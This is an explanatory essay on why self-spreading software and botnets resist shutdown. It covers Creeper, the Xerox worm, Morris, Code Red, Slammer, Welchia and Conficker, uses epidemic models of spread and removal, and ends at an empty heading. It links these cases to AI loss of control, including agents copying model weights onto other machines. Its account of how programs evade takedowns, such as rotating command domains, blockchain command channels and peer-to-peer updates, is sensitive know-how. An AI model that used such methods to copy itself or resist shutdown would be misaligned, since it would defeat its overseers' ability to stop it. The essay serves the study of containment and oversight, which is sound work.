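# Why Self-Spreading Software and Distributed Networks Are Hard to Shut Down, and What That Means for AI

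## What shutting down a distributed program requires

A distributed program runs on many computers that exchange messages to keep the work going. Most have an owner who can switch them off, but some have kept running for years after their makers, their victims or a government tried to stop them. Since the 1980s, people have released software that copied itself from machine to machine faster than anyone could delete it, criminals have assembled networks of millions of hijacked devices, and volunteers have kept file-sharing systems running after courts ruled against the companies behind them. Some attempts to stop such programs worked. People who study artificial intelligence are now interested in why others failed, because an AI model is also a program that can exist in many copies.

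### Worms, botnets and AI models

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help. Spafford, in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* (2003), treats Slammer, which spread in January 2003, as a clear example. A virus also copies itself, but it adds its code to other programs and runs only when one of them runs. Elk Cloner, which appeared on Apple II computers in 1981, was an early example. The line between the two has blurred. Souppaya and Scarfone (2013), in *Guide to Malware Incident Prevention and Handling for Desktops and Laptops*, a manual from the US standards institute NIST, observe that much malicious software (malware) now mixes methods, and they advise organizations not to spend much time classifying it. One difference still matters to anyone trying to stop the spread, which is that a virus often can't spread until somebody opens a file.

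Worms commonly get in through a software flaw, which an update called a patch can close. Programmers at Berkeley, for instance, posted patches on the evening after the Morris worm appeared in November 1988. A patch keeps new copies out of a machine but does not necessarily remove one that is already there.

A botnet is a set of infected computers that carry out commands from whoever controls the malicious software on them. In March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, mostly hardware such as video recorders, web cameras and routers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026). A botnet's operators send commands over a command channel. The operators of Aisuru, one of the four, allegedly used theirs to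 send more than 200,000 commands, each to flood a target with traffic. A takedown is a coordinated effort to seize or disable a command channel, which the authorities did in March 2026 by seizing internet domains and virtual servers.

AI spreads as a file containing a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, such as many of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A hosted model, such as those behind ChatGPT, runs only on its provider's servers, and users reach it over the internet. An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can take many steps without a person directing each one. For example, a coding agent given a bug report can read the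 files, change them, run the tests and try again.

These properties explain why people now ask whether AI can be shut down, as they used to ask about worms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* treats the spread of risk from released weights as irreversible, and researchers have begun to test whether agents can set up working copies of models on other machines. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either impossible or extremely costly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole scheme of responses on the difference between "impossible" and "extremely costly". Older software provides decades of evidence about where the boundary between the two falls.

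### Stopping, removing and preventing return

"Shutting it down" can refer to three different goals. The most modest is to stop one copy, and pulling a plug will usually do that. But disconnecting a computer can also cause damage. Souppaya and Scarfone describe malware that contacts another computer at intervals and may overwrite everything on the disk if someone cuts the connection.

Removing all the copies is a different task because nobody has a list of them. In November 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced in *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) that it and its partners had deleted Gootloader, a program that opened the way for ransom attacks, from over 100 servers. Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. The two numbers aren't directly comparable because the servers included hacked websites, while the 25,000 is a running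 total over eight years, and many of those machines must be clean or scrapped by now. Still, a nonprofit partner, the Shadowserver Foundation, was helping to identify infected systems and notify their owners, which is slow work that is needed even after a domain is seized.

Shutting down a distributed program also requires keeping it from coming back. A machine with an open flaw can catch the same worm again an hour after someone has cleaned it. Copies also survive in places where nobody looks, such as backups and memory sticks, and Souppaya and Scarfone warn that a stick can start an infection years later. The program's developers may also rebuild it. Kimwolf was one of the four botnets in the March 2026 operation. Months after police had seized its servers and arrested an alleged operator, its developers released a new version, CyberScoop reported in *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns,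 researchers say*. The new version fetches its orders from the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger with no central server to seize.

A takedown can do everything it was meant to do and still reach none of these goals. In 2026, the security company CrowdStrike and several governments cut off the command channel of Sality, a botnet active since 2003. They diverted its traffic to a sinkhole, a server that defenders run to receive what infected machines send to their controllers. Cutting off a botnet's orders leaves its copies on the infected computers with nobody controlling them, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* (2026) describes the work of cleaning those computers as still under way.

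### Creeper and Reaper

The earliest known case, Creeper, was easy to shut down because only one copy existed at any time. Bob Thomas, a programmer at the research firm Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), made it in 1971 to demonstrate a way for programs to move around the ARPANET, the American research network that preceded the internet, so that they could run on idle computers or where the data was stored. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes how Creeper would start to print a file, stop, find another machine with the same operating system, transfer itself there along with its files, and carry on. It also printed a line daring the reader to catch it.

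Ray Tomlinson, a colleague better known for inventing network email, then wrote a version that sometimes copied itself instead of moving. In OSnews' *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper* (2014) he recalled having in mind a program that comes across signs of more data elsewhere and splits off a twin to deal with it. Each twin would end when its work ended, so nobody would need to hunt it down. But software has bugs, and a copy that failed to notice it had already visited a site might go on jumping and replicating forever. Reaper was the remedy, a second program that traveled the same network and logged out every Creeper it found. (Asked directly about his motive later in the interview, Tomlinson gave another: the satisfaction of having done it.)

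Reaper worked under nearly ideal conditions. At most 28 sites ran the operating system that Creeper needed, so Reaper could keep track of the hosts it visited and go to all of them. Their operators were collaborators who had permitted the underlying software, which would accept Reaper as readily as Creeper. Tomlinson remembered the difficulty of determining whether Reaper had finished. A break in the network would have left some machines unvisited. A moving target makes this harder, because a copy can jump from an unchecked machine to one that Reaper has just left.

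The evidence for all this is thin. Tomlinson gave his interview more than forty years after the event and had kept no code. *50 years of malware?* (Kopriva, 2021) traces the popular retellings back to their sources and finds that neither version of Creeper was malicious, and that Tomlinson's version and Reaper came an unknown time after the original. So the common description of Reaper as the first antivirus program is a stretch. When the interviewer suggested a modern Reaper to chase hostile programs across today's networks, Tomlinson considered the idea for what he estimated was 45 seconds and judged it impractical.

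### The worm at Xerox

John Shoch and Jon Hupp ran into the problem by accident, and on a larger scale. In the late 1970s, the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center, where they worked, had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network. Many stood idle at night, so Shoch and Hupp wrote programs to use them. They took the name "worm" from John Brunner's novel *The Shockwave Rider* (1975), in which a character explains that nobody can kill a certain "tapeworm" program without demolishing the network.

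A Xerox worm consisted of segments, each running on its own machine and storing the number of machines the whole worm should occupy. The segments regularly sent one another status reports. When one stopped reporting, the rest treated it as dead, and one of them queried other machines until it found an idle one to replace it. The idle machine then restarted over the network and loaded the worm from the segment that had found it. The worm could not seize machines by force, because an Alto gave outsiders no way to take control from a running program. Shoch and Hupp also left out the code for writing to disks so that their colleagues could trust the worms. One worm displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, and another was an alarm clock that rang the user's telephone.

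The replacement rule that let a worm survive the loss of a machine also caused the accident. The researchers left a small worm running overnight as a test and found dozens of machines crashed the next morning. When someone restarted a machine, it briefly ran its usual memory test, picked up the worm and crashed again. The researchers guessed that a copy had been corrupted in transit between machines, so its start-up code no longer worked. Each new segment then failed as it started, which left the worm short of segments, so the surviving segments kept looking for more machines. Nobody could tell where those segments were running, and the building was large, with some rooms locked.

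The pair had built in an emergency stop because of what they called "an ill-formed but very real concern". It was what is now called a kill switch, a signal that makes every copy of a program stop. They sent one special packet into the network from a separate control program, and all worm activity ceased. This left 100 crashed Altos around the building. They could not receive anything over the network, so somebody had to walk up to each one and restart it.

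Reaper had to go from machine to machine, so its task grew with the number of machines, and it needed a way to locate them. The stop packet reached every segment at once, and the researchers did not need to know where any of them was. But a stop signal works only on a copy that can still recognize it. The researchers guessed that the corrupted copy was damaged in its start-up code. If the damage had instead hit the code that recognized the stop packet, they would have had to go around the building and stop the machines by hand.

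Shoch and Hupp then looked for other ways a worm could grow out of control. One was a split in the network. If a worm has two segments at opposite ends of a cable and someone disconnects the middle, each segment treats the other as dead and starts a new one, leaving two worms of two segments each. Defenders often divide a network to contain an outbreak, but doing so would make this worm multiply. The researchers added more checks, made each segment delete itself if it kept failing to hear from the others, and wrote a "worm watcher" that could shut down any worm that grew past a limit. After that, the worms ran without fault until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month.

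### Five requirements

Shutting down a distributed program requires finding the copies, reaching them, having the power to stop them, acting faster than they spread, and accepting the consequences of stopping them. Tomlinson's setup almost guaranteed that he could do all five. Shoch and Hupp could not find the copies or enter the locked rooms, but their packet got around both problems. In every hard case since, including worms, botnets, file-sharing networks and automated systems, at least one of the five has been missing.

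Finding copies is tedious even inside a single organization. People switch computers off, carry them elsewhere, or run a second operating system that hides an infection in the first. Souppaya and Scarfone estimate that tracing one infected machine through several layers of network equipment can take hours. They suggest disconnecting the machine and waiting for its user to complain as a last resort.

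A machine that is easy to find can still be out of reach because it is switched off, behind a locked door or in another country. In the Sality operation, dealing with the domains alone required action in Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and the United States.

Stopping a copy requires both the technical means and the legal authority. Shoch and Hupp could put a stop signal in their program because they had written it, but criminals do not provide one for the people trying to stop theirs. The American authorities obtained a court's authorization before they deleted Gootloader from other people's servers. Companies also need to settle who has authority over their own networks, and Souppaya and Scarfone recommend doing so in advance, with a policy that names who may cut off part of the network and prior written permission for the staff who would lock machines out.

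To shut down a program that copies itself, a team must remove copies faster than the program makes them. Suppose the number of copies doubles every hour and the team removes a third of them at the end of each hour. Starting from 100, there are 200 copies before the team acts and about 133 after. After ten hours, there are nearly 1,800. The number falls only if the team removes more than half of the copies every hour, and the team has to start early, while half is still a small number. A worm can do serious damage within minutes or hours, according to Souppaya and Scarfone, while antivirus companies may take hours or days to add a new threat to their databases.

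The disruption caused by a shutdown tends to get the least attention beforehand. At Xerox, it was limited to a morning of restarting research computers. For a hospital or a bank, it may do more harm than the malware, and Souppaya and Scarfone accept that an organization may reasonably leave an infected machine running if it performs a critical function. In their example, an organization shuts down its mail servers to halt an infection, but finding and patching every vulnerable machine could take weeks, and it cannot go without email for that long. When the service comes back, some overlooked machine will almost certainly start spreading the malware again. They advise keeping the restrictions in place until so few infected and vulnerable machines remain that a new outbreak would do little harm, and then restoring email.

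## How fast worms spread and how fast defenders must react

Whether defenders can remove a worm faster than it copies itself depends on two rates, which researchers combine in an equation from the study of infectious disease:

di/dt = βi(1 − i) − δi

Here i is the share of vulnerable machines that are infected, and di/dt is how fast that share is changing. The infection rate β (beta) is the number of machines that one infected machine would infect per hour if all the others were clean. As an outbreak grows, more infection attempts hit machines that already have the worm, so the equation multiplies β by the clean share, 1 − i. The removal rate δ (delta) is how fast people clean infected machines, so an infection lasts 1/δ hours on average. A cleaned machine can catch the worm again.

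### The threshold

At the start of an outbreak almost every vulnerable machine is clean, so 1 − i is close to 1 and the equation simplifies to di/dt = (β − δ)i. If β is larger than δ, the infected share grows exponentially, by a factor of e^((β − δ)t) in t hours. Setting that factor equal to 2 gives the doubling time, ln 2/(β − δ), where ln 2 is about 0.69. If δ is larger, the worm dies out, because one infected machine infects β others per hour for 1/δ hours, and the total, β/δ, is below one.

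Growth slows as fewer uninfected machines remain, and it stops when new infections and removals balance. This happens when β(1 − i) = δ, so the infected share settles at 1 − δ/β. If a worm has β = 2 per hour and defenders take two hours on average to clean a machine (δ = 0.5 per hour), infections double every 28 minutes at first and level off at 75 percent of vulnerable machines. If the defenders work twice as fast, infections level off at 50 percent and stay there as long as the defenders keep up that pace. To eliminate the worm, they have to clean machines within half an hour on average.

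Patching a machine does more than cleaning it, because patching removes the machine from the vulnerable population and so lowers β. For a worm that tries random internet addresses, *Internet Quarantine* (Moore, Shannon and colleagues, 2003) gives β = rN/2^32, where r is the number of addresses each copy tries per unit of time, N is the number of vulnerable machines, and 2^32, about 4.3 billion, is the number of possible addresses. Patching half the vulnerable machines therefore halves β.

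Kephart and White applied this kind of model to computer viruses in 1991 and showed that even limited defenses work as long as the infection rate stays below the threshold. Viruses at the time needed people to spread them. Moore and colleagues point out that worms infect machines many orders of magnitude faster than those viruses did, while people clean machines at roughly the same pace as before, so defenders can no longer expect the infection rate to stay below the threshold.

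The steady level also turns up in practice. Blaster, a worm that attacked Windows computers in August 2003, was still around two years later, but on different machines. Jose Nazario of the security company Arbor Networks kept seeing new hosts appear as owners cleaned the original ones or shut them off, according to eWeek's *Two Years Later, Blaster Worm Still Squirming*. (Conficker, a worm from 2008, left infections that lasted even longer.)

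### The Morris worm

The first worm to cause trouble across the internet did its damage in a way the equation leaves out. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released it on the evening of November 2, 1988. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) describes how it got in through flaws in a common mail program and a program for looking up users, guessed passwords, and a feature that let people log in from trusted machines without a password. The worm ran only on two makes of computer with the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system. It contained no destructive code.

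Morris had tried to limit the number of copies per machine. Each copy checked for another on the same computer, and if it found one, a randomly chosen one of the two was supposed to quit. But one copy in seven skipped the check and became, in Spafford's word, "immortal". Spafford suggests that this was a precaution against defenders running a fake worm that answered the check and caused the real copies to quit. The check was also unreliable, since the copy that was meant to quit kept running until it had done much of its password guessing, and on a busy machine two copies could fail to connect at all.

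So copies of the worm piled up on individual machines. One machine in the physics department at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell in a single night. If all of them had succeeded, about 32 of the copies would have been immortal. On a gateway machine at the University of Utah, the number of programs waiting for the processor, normally below 10 at night, reached 100. Princeton's main computer crashed when that number reached 68. In the model, i counts a machine with thirty copies the same as a machine with one, so it doesn't measure this extra load, which mattered a great deal to the people who ran these computers.

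The overload also slowed the response. Spafford noticed the trouble at Purdue University at 7:30 the next morning, but the machines were too overloaded to show him his mail, which included a warning about the worm from Berkeley. He took the problem for a recurring hardware fault and asked for a restart. At 3:34 a.m., a friend Morris had telephoned had anonymously sent out three steps for stopping the worm, but congestion delayed the message for more than 24 hours. Berkeley's first patch closed only the hole in the mail program, and that afternoon Purdue found patched machines infected again. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for over twelve hours that the patch was not enough but had not publicized it. The fuller patches of that evening arrived corrupted, and many sites didn't get them until the following day. Some sites had meanwhile disconnected from the network to keep the worm out,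 which also kept them from receiving the instructions.

Even so, most machines were back on the network by November 8, and traffic was close to normal. The last recorded infection attempts came in early December. Specialists who met that week credited the recovery almost entirely to an informal circle of Unix experts who knew one another. That kind of defense works for a few thousand machines with skilled administrators, but it would not have scaled to the millions of home computers that came later.

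The number of machines the worm infected is uncertain. The usual figure, 6,000, is a tenth of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet, so it looks more like a rounded fraction of the total than a count. In 1991 Spafford wrote that the worm had affected less than 5 percent of machines, or under 3,000. By 2003 he was citing estimates of 3,000 to 6,000. Local figures are firmer. For instance, the research institute SRI shut down over 120 machines and found between a third and a half of them infected.

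### Code Red

By 2001, researchers could measure an outbreak from outside by watching large blocks of unused internet addresses, where nobody has a good reason to send anything, and recording which machines tried to connect. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002) used this method to follow a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server software in July 2001. Microsoft had released a patch in late June.

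The first version of Code Red, which appeared on July 12, spread slowly because all its copies worked through the same list of addresses and kept trying machines that other copies had already tried. On July 19 a version with properly random lists appeared, and 359,104 addresses showed signs of infection in under 14 hours. At its peak, it infected more than 2,000 machines a minute. It stopped spreading at midnight, Universal Time, because its author had programmed it to switch to attacking the White House website.

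Code Red was stored only in a computer's memory, so a restart removed it. But so many copies were searching for targets that some machines caught the worm while their owners were installing the patch. The δ term describes this situation, where a machine is easy to clean but can be infected again.

News coverage reported that the worm was due to start spreading again on August 1. To see whether people were preparing, the researchers tested 10,000 of the originally infected machines each day. In the last week of July, the patched share rose by about 1.5 percent a day. When the worm returned, it reached about 275,000 addresses in a day, and the patched share climbed from 32 to 64 percent. Many owners may not have known they had anything to patch. The number of infected machines rose at around 8 a.m. local time and fell in the evening, as it would if they were office computers whose users didn't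 know they were running a web server.

Counting addresses can overstate or understate the number of infected machines. Between August 2 and August 16 the researchers saw about two million addresses sending out the worm, but never more than 143,000 in any ten-minute period. Many internet providers give a computer a new address each time it connects, so one machine can be counted a dozen times over two weeks. Machines in an office or household that share a single address, on the other hand, are counted as one. The figure of 359,104 covers a single day, so changing addresses inflate it less.

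### Slammer

The Slammer worm attacked Microsoft's database software early on January 25, 2003 (Universal Time). The flaw it exploited had been discovered six months earlier, and a patch already existed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that in the first minute each copy infected about seven machines a minute, and the number of copies doubled every 8.5 seconds. At that rate, one copy would become 75,000 in about 16 doublings, or 138 seconds.

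Slammer's published doubling time is probably too long. Sixty seconds divided by seven infections is 8.6 seconds, which is the time one copy takes to make another, or 1/β. The doubling time is ln 2/β, about 6 seconds, because new copies start copying before that interval is over. The same researchers' figure of 37 minutes for Code Red has the same problem, since it is 60 minutes divided by a fitted rate of 1.6 infections per hour. The formula gives 26 minutes. At 6 seconds per doubling, Slammer would have needed about a minute and a half to reach 75,000 infections.

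Slammer took longer to spread than either calculation suggests because its growth didn't stay exponential. The slides *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* show that it followed the classic growth curve for only about the first 40 seconds. An infected machine sent about 4,000 probes a second early on, so 75,000 machines should have sent 300 million a second. The measured peak, after about three minutes, was 55 million a second, because the copies were competing for the same network connections and some networks had failed under the load. The worm still reached 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

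Slammer spread so fast because it fit into a single 404-byte packet that needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and spent most of its time waiting for answers. On a line of 100 megabits per second, Slammer could in principle send more than 30,000 copies a second. A 140-gigabyte file of AI weights would take about three hours to cross the same line once.

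*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour and treats this as a minimum. Slammer's random-number generator had errors, so many copies cycled through a limited set of addresses and never reached the ones the researchers were monitoring. As a rough check, the formula for β gives about 125,000 vulnerable machines, based on seven infections a minute at 4,000 probes a second.

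Like the Morris worm, Slammer carried nothing destructive but did harm through the traffic it generated. It interrupted part of Bank of America's cash machine network and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call center in Bellevue, Washington, and airlines canceled flights. Many network operators responded within an hour by blocking the type of packet it used. This relieved the congestion but "did nothing to limit the worm's spread", since nearly every vulnerable machine was already infected. Blocking was also unusually practical because Slammer used a channel that hardly anyone needed for important traffic. If it had used the channel that carries web pages, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm.

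The worm's constant traffic exposed the infected machines. The researchers point out that a more careful author could have made the worm stop sending traffic after ten minutes, once it had reached every machine it could. Defenders would then have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected machines.

### How fast and how wide a quarantine has to be

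Since people can't patch machines in minutes, Moore and colleagues asked in *Internet Quarantine* whether networks could at least stop infected machines from reaching clean ones. They simulated a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each copy sending ten probes a second, and varied how long the defenses took to react and how many networks took part. For each setting, they ran at least 100 simulations and reported the infection level that 95 percent of runs stayed below after 24 hours. They chose this measure because they reasonably expected a defense built for the average outbreak to fail regularly.

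They compared two defenses. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from addresses known to be infected, while content filtering blocks any packet that contains the worm's code, wherever it comes from. In the ideal case, with every network taking part, blacklisting kept the infection below 1 percent if each infected machine was on the list within 20 minutes. Content filtering achieved the same result with a reaction time of two hours.

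The 20-minute limit follows from the threshold, because 1/β for the simulated worm is almost exactly 20 minutes. A machine blocked sooner than that infects fewer than one other on average, so the outbreak dies out. If blocking takes longer, the worm keeps spreading and, given unlimited time, reaches every vulnerable machine. Content filtering gives defenders more time because they have to identify the worm only once. The worm spreads freely until the filter is switched on, then stops everywhere. A worm that changes its own code from copy to copy would remove most of that advantage.

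The simulated worm was somewhat faster than the real one. At the fitted rate of 1.6 infections per hour, a copy of Code Red needed about 37 minutes to infect another machine, so a blacklist could have taken nearly twice as long as in the simulation. Faster worms leave much less time. At 100 probes a second, blacklisting had to work within 3 minutes and content filtering within 18 to hold the infection to 10 percent. At 1,000 probes a second, content filtering had to start within 2 minutes. Slammer had fewer victims, but each sent about 4,000 probes a second, which gave it nearly the same β as this last case. Operators put up filters within the hour, which was some thirty times too slow.

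Reacting in time was not enough if too few networks took part. With a two-hour reaction time, which had worked in the ideal case, the simulated Code Red still infected over a quarter of the vulnerable machines when 75 percent of networks filtered traffic at their own borders. Filtering by large internet providers worked much better because they carry other networks' traffic. The top ten alone were on nearly 90 percent of the paths between vulnerable machines. If the 20 best-connected providers filtered all traffic passing through them, the worm reached only a minority of machines, and with 40 it reached less than 5 percent. This is the paper's most encouraging result for defenders, because 40 companies can plausibly coordinate, whereas thousands of networks probably can't.

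Filtering by the top 100 providers still could not hold the infection below 18 percent against a worm that sent 100 probes a second, even with a reaction time of less than a second. Those providers covered 99.7 percent of the paths between networks, but a fast worm found enough victims through the remaining paths. For aggressive worms, a small gap in coverage can therefore matter more than a delay in reacting.

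People cannot react to a worm within minutes or seconds, so researchers turned to automatic defenses. *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* (Weaver, Staniford and Paxson, 2004) describes methods for network hardware that can stop a scanning machine after fewer than ten attempts, with few false alarms. If 75,000 of 4.3 billion addresses belong to vulnerable machines, ten random attempts have less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of finding a victim, so a machine will rarely infect another before it is stopped. Inside a company where one address in five is vulnerable, though, ten attempts find two victims on average, which is enough for the worm to keep spreading. The method also works only against worms that scan for victims. Researchers had already described "flash worms", which would carry a complete list of their victims and have no need to scan.

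### Welchia and the idea of a counter-worm

If people patch their machines too slowly, a second worm might do it for them. This counter-worm would enter through the same flaw, remove the first worm and install the patch, and it would spread just as fast. People have suggested this repeatedly, and Weaver and Ellis (2006) titled their response *White Worms Don't Work*.

In August 2003, about a week after Blaster appeared, someone released a worm to remove it. The new worm, called Welchia or Nachi, entered Windows computers through the flaw that Blaster used and through a second one. According to Naraine (2003), in *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*, it then deleted Blaster's program file, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. To find its next targets, it sent out pings, short messages that check whether a machine is switched on.

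The worm's pings overwhelmed the networks it was supposed to protect. The security company Symantec reported severe disruption inside large organizations, where staff trying to clean up after Blaster couldn't reach the machines and servers they needed. Rowe (2003), who managed technology services at Oakland University in Michigan, told a mailing list for security staff that the flood had "effectively stopped all traffic" there, although a power outage was adding to the trouble. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* also attributes the disruption to the downloads, since thousands of computers on one network could be fetching the same patch at once.

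The US Navy, the best-documented victim, had avoided Blaster because its antivirus software recognized the worm and kept it out. The Navy had also been testing Microsoft's patch for about a month, because earlier patches had caused trouble, and was about to install it. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that Welchia then infected thousands of computers and brought web services on 50,000 of them almost to a standstill. Antivirus software that could detect Welchia arrived on Monday night, and by Wednesday morning the Navy and its contractor had contained the worm without shutting down the network. An officer in charge regretted not having installed the patch two days earlier. Weaver (2003), who had worked on the Slammer studies, told a security mailing list that the incident should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms. Weaver also passed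 on a report that three-quarters of the network had been unusable, but the network had about 97,000 users at the time, so 50,000 computers would be nearer to half.

A better counter-worm than Welchia could send fewer pings and spread out its downloads, but slowing it down gives up the speed that was the reason for using a worm. A counter-worm also starts late. Suppose a worm has 1,000 copies when somebody releases one copy of a counter-worm that spreads equally fast. The first worm keeps its thousandfold lead until the clean machines run out. The counter-worm can still enter infected machines afterwards if the first worm has left the flaw open, but by then the outbreak has happened. Against Slammer, someone would have had to write, test and release a counter-worm within seconds. Against Blaster there was time, but owners could also have installed the patch themselves in that time, after checking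 that it didn't break anything. A counter-worm takes away that choice and restarts their computers without permission.

Welchia may have slowed Blaster. Internet News' *Blaster 'Fixer' Worm Sprouts New Versions* reported that Symantec saw new Blaster infections fall by 15 to 20 percent over two days while Welchia was spreading. But people were also patching and cleaning their machines on those days, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the drop, if any, Welchia caused. *The Blaster Worm* (Bailey, Cooke and colleagues, 2005) found that Blaster was still active despite Welchia, the clean-up efforts and a removal tool from Microsoft.

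People were also slow to remove Welchia. In *Nachi/Welchia Aftermath*, a message to other network operators, Van Dussen (2004) estimated that operators and their customers had cleaned only 20 to 30 percent of the infected machines by the end of 2003. But the worm was programmed to delete itself when a computer restarted on or after January 1, 2004, and within three weeks of that date Van Dussen saw network traffic return to normal.

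## Conficker: a worm cut off from its makers but never removed

Welchia disappeared because its author had given it an end date, but Conficker, which appeared five years later, had no such limit. Defenders cut most of its copies off from its makers within a few months, yet the copies stayed on the infected machines for years. The defenders' records from those years are the best evidence available on how long machines stay infected.

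### The outbreak

Microsoft released a patch for the flaw on October 23, 2008, without waiting for its usual monthly date, because a worm could use the flaw to spread. Conficker appeared on November 21. SRI was monitoring a block of unused internet addresses and normally saw about 3,000 machines an hour trying to get in by that route. The number began to rise at 6 p.m. on November 20 and reached 115,000 by 9 a.m. the next day. These figures are from The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a review that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned and that draws on interviews with 15 of the defenders.

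By late December, SRI estimated that 1 to 1.5 million computers had the worm. In January 2009, the security firm Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch. Many people with pirated copies of Windows avoided updates because they feared an update would disable their software.

A second version, variant B, came out on December 29 and also spread on memory sticks and through shared folders with weak passwords, so the patch alone no longer kept it out. People who saved their files to a stick before cleaning a computer reinstalled the worm when they plugged the stick back in. Conficker also switched off Windows' automatic updates and blocked the websites of security companies. Microsoft released a removal tool through automatic updates on January 11, so the tool could not reach many of the machines that needed it.

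### A new list of domains every day

Earlier botnets had checked for commands at a few dozen fixed domains (web addresses such as example.com), which defenders had learned to block. Each copy of Conficker instead used the date to compute a new list of 250 random-looking domains every day, and tried them all. Conficker's makers could run the same calculation, so they needed to register only one of the day's domains to reach the infected machines. Defenders had to stop them from registering any of the 250, every day.

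Researchers soon extracted the calculation from the worm's code. They could then work out future lists, register the domains before the worm's makers did and point them at sinkholes. But owning a domain didn't let them command the machines that contacted it, because Conficker accepted only files signed with a secret key that presumably only its makers had. Police have since used captured command channels to remove other malicious programs, but nobody without the key could make Conficker delete itself this way.

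Registering domains also cost money. In November 2008, the security company FireEye had used the same method against Srizbi, a botnet that sent spam. FireEye could afford to do this for only about two weeks, and Srizbi's operators then regained control. By January 2009, the firm Support Intelligence was registering 500 Conficker domains a day at its own expense, according to *Conficker Summary and Review* by Piscitello (2010), who worked for ICANN, the organization that coordinates the internet's domain name system. Other companies had begun to contribute, but the work still depended heavily on one person.

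### The Conficker Working Group

The blocking was affordable because the registries cooperated. Each registry manages all the domains with a given ending, such as .com, and can withhold a name without anyone having to buy it. On February 3, 2009, people from ICANN, Microsoft, the FBI, several research groups and the companies running .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz met in Atlanta. The registries volunteered to block the names, and ICANN agreed to waive its fees. China's registry, which the organizers had expected to be difficult, agreed as soon as a national holiday was over.

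The Conficker Working Group announced itself on February 12. Its members included the security companies Symantec and F-Secure, Arbor Networks, AOL, the Shadowserver Foundation and researchers at Georgia Tech. Georgia Tech stored the sinkhole data because competing companies accepted the university as neutral. Most of the core members already knew one another. They were volunteers, and many had unrelated full-time jobs. By the day of the announcement, the group had registered every Conficker domain for the next ten days.

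The worm's makers responded within weeks. Variant C, identified in late February, computed 50,000 domains a day instead of 250 and spread them over about 110 domain endings, most of them belonging to individual countries. It was due to start using the new list on April 1. The group had less than three weeks to persuade more than a hundred registries to cooperate, some of which had never dealt with security researchers.

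ICANN's staff contacted each registry individually, with a briefing on the threat and its own list of names to block. They also asked the registries' regional associations to pass on the warning. Some companies ran the technical side of several registries, which shortened the work. Afilias, for example, managed the domain endings of about a dozen countries. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. Others wanted a court order, and Piscitello notes that when the list changes daily, even a day's delay can make blocking ineffective. A few thought blocking the names would break their own country's rules.

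The vast majority of registries agreed to help. According to The Rendon Group, the defenders blocked all the domains on April 1, though it is unclear how they could have done so if a few registries had declined. Either way, Conficker's makers did not get an update through that day.

The group also had to avoid breaking legitimate websites, because the random-looking names sometimes belonged to someone already. One domain on the list for March 13 belonged to Southwest Airlines. Calls from millions of infected machines could have slowed or crashed the airline's website, so the airline redirected the domain to a sinkhole. Members investigated such cases every day and had suspicious sites taken down, all without supervision from a regulator. They occasionally shut down a legitimate site by mistake and restored it when the owner complained.

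### What one missed domain was worth

Every infected machine tried all 250 domains on the shorter list, so a single missed domain could let the worm's makers reach all those machines. In March 2009, members of the group made errors in the lists and left a few domains unregistered. (The Rendon Group gives the number as two in one passage and three in another.) The worm's makers used these domains to move machines from variant B to variant C, and nearly a million computers were soon running C.

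Variant C's longer list of 50,000 domains was much harder to block, but each machine tried only 500 of them a day, chosen at random. If the defenders missed one domain and the worm's makers registered it, each machine had a 1 percent chance of trying it that day. Variant C showed up at a little over a million internet addresses in April 2009, so one missed domain would have reached perhaps 10,000 machines.

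If the authors register k missed domains, the chance that a machine finds at least one that day is about 1 − 0.99^k. With 100 missed domains, that is 63 percent. Defenders could therefore block 99.8 percent of the list and still lose most of the machines in a day, provided the authors noticed the gaps and paid for the names. Even with only one missed domain a day, the authors could reach about a quarter of the machines within a month.

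And variant C didn't depend on the list of 50,000 domains, because its copies could find one another and pass updates directly from machine to machine. Some members of the Working Group suspected that the domains were mainly meant to exhaust the group. In the second week of April, with the domains blocked, Conficker's makers used the direct connections between copies to deliver variant E. It installed a program that sent spam and another that showed false virus warnings and sold a worthless remedy for $50 to $100. Variant E removed itself on May 3 and left variant C in place.

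This route reached only a small part of the botnet. eWeek's *Conficker Infection Analysis Turns Spotlight on Number of Compromises* reports that the security company Kaspersky Lab watched the direct connections for 24 hours and counted 200,652 internet addresses. Total infections were in the millions. The machines still running variants A and B had no such connections and could only keep trying their 250 domains.

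### The group's verdict on itself

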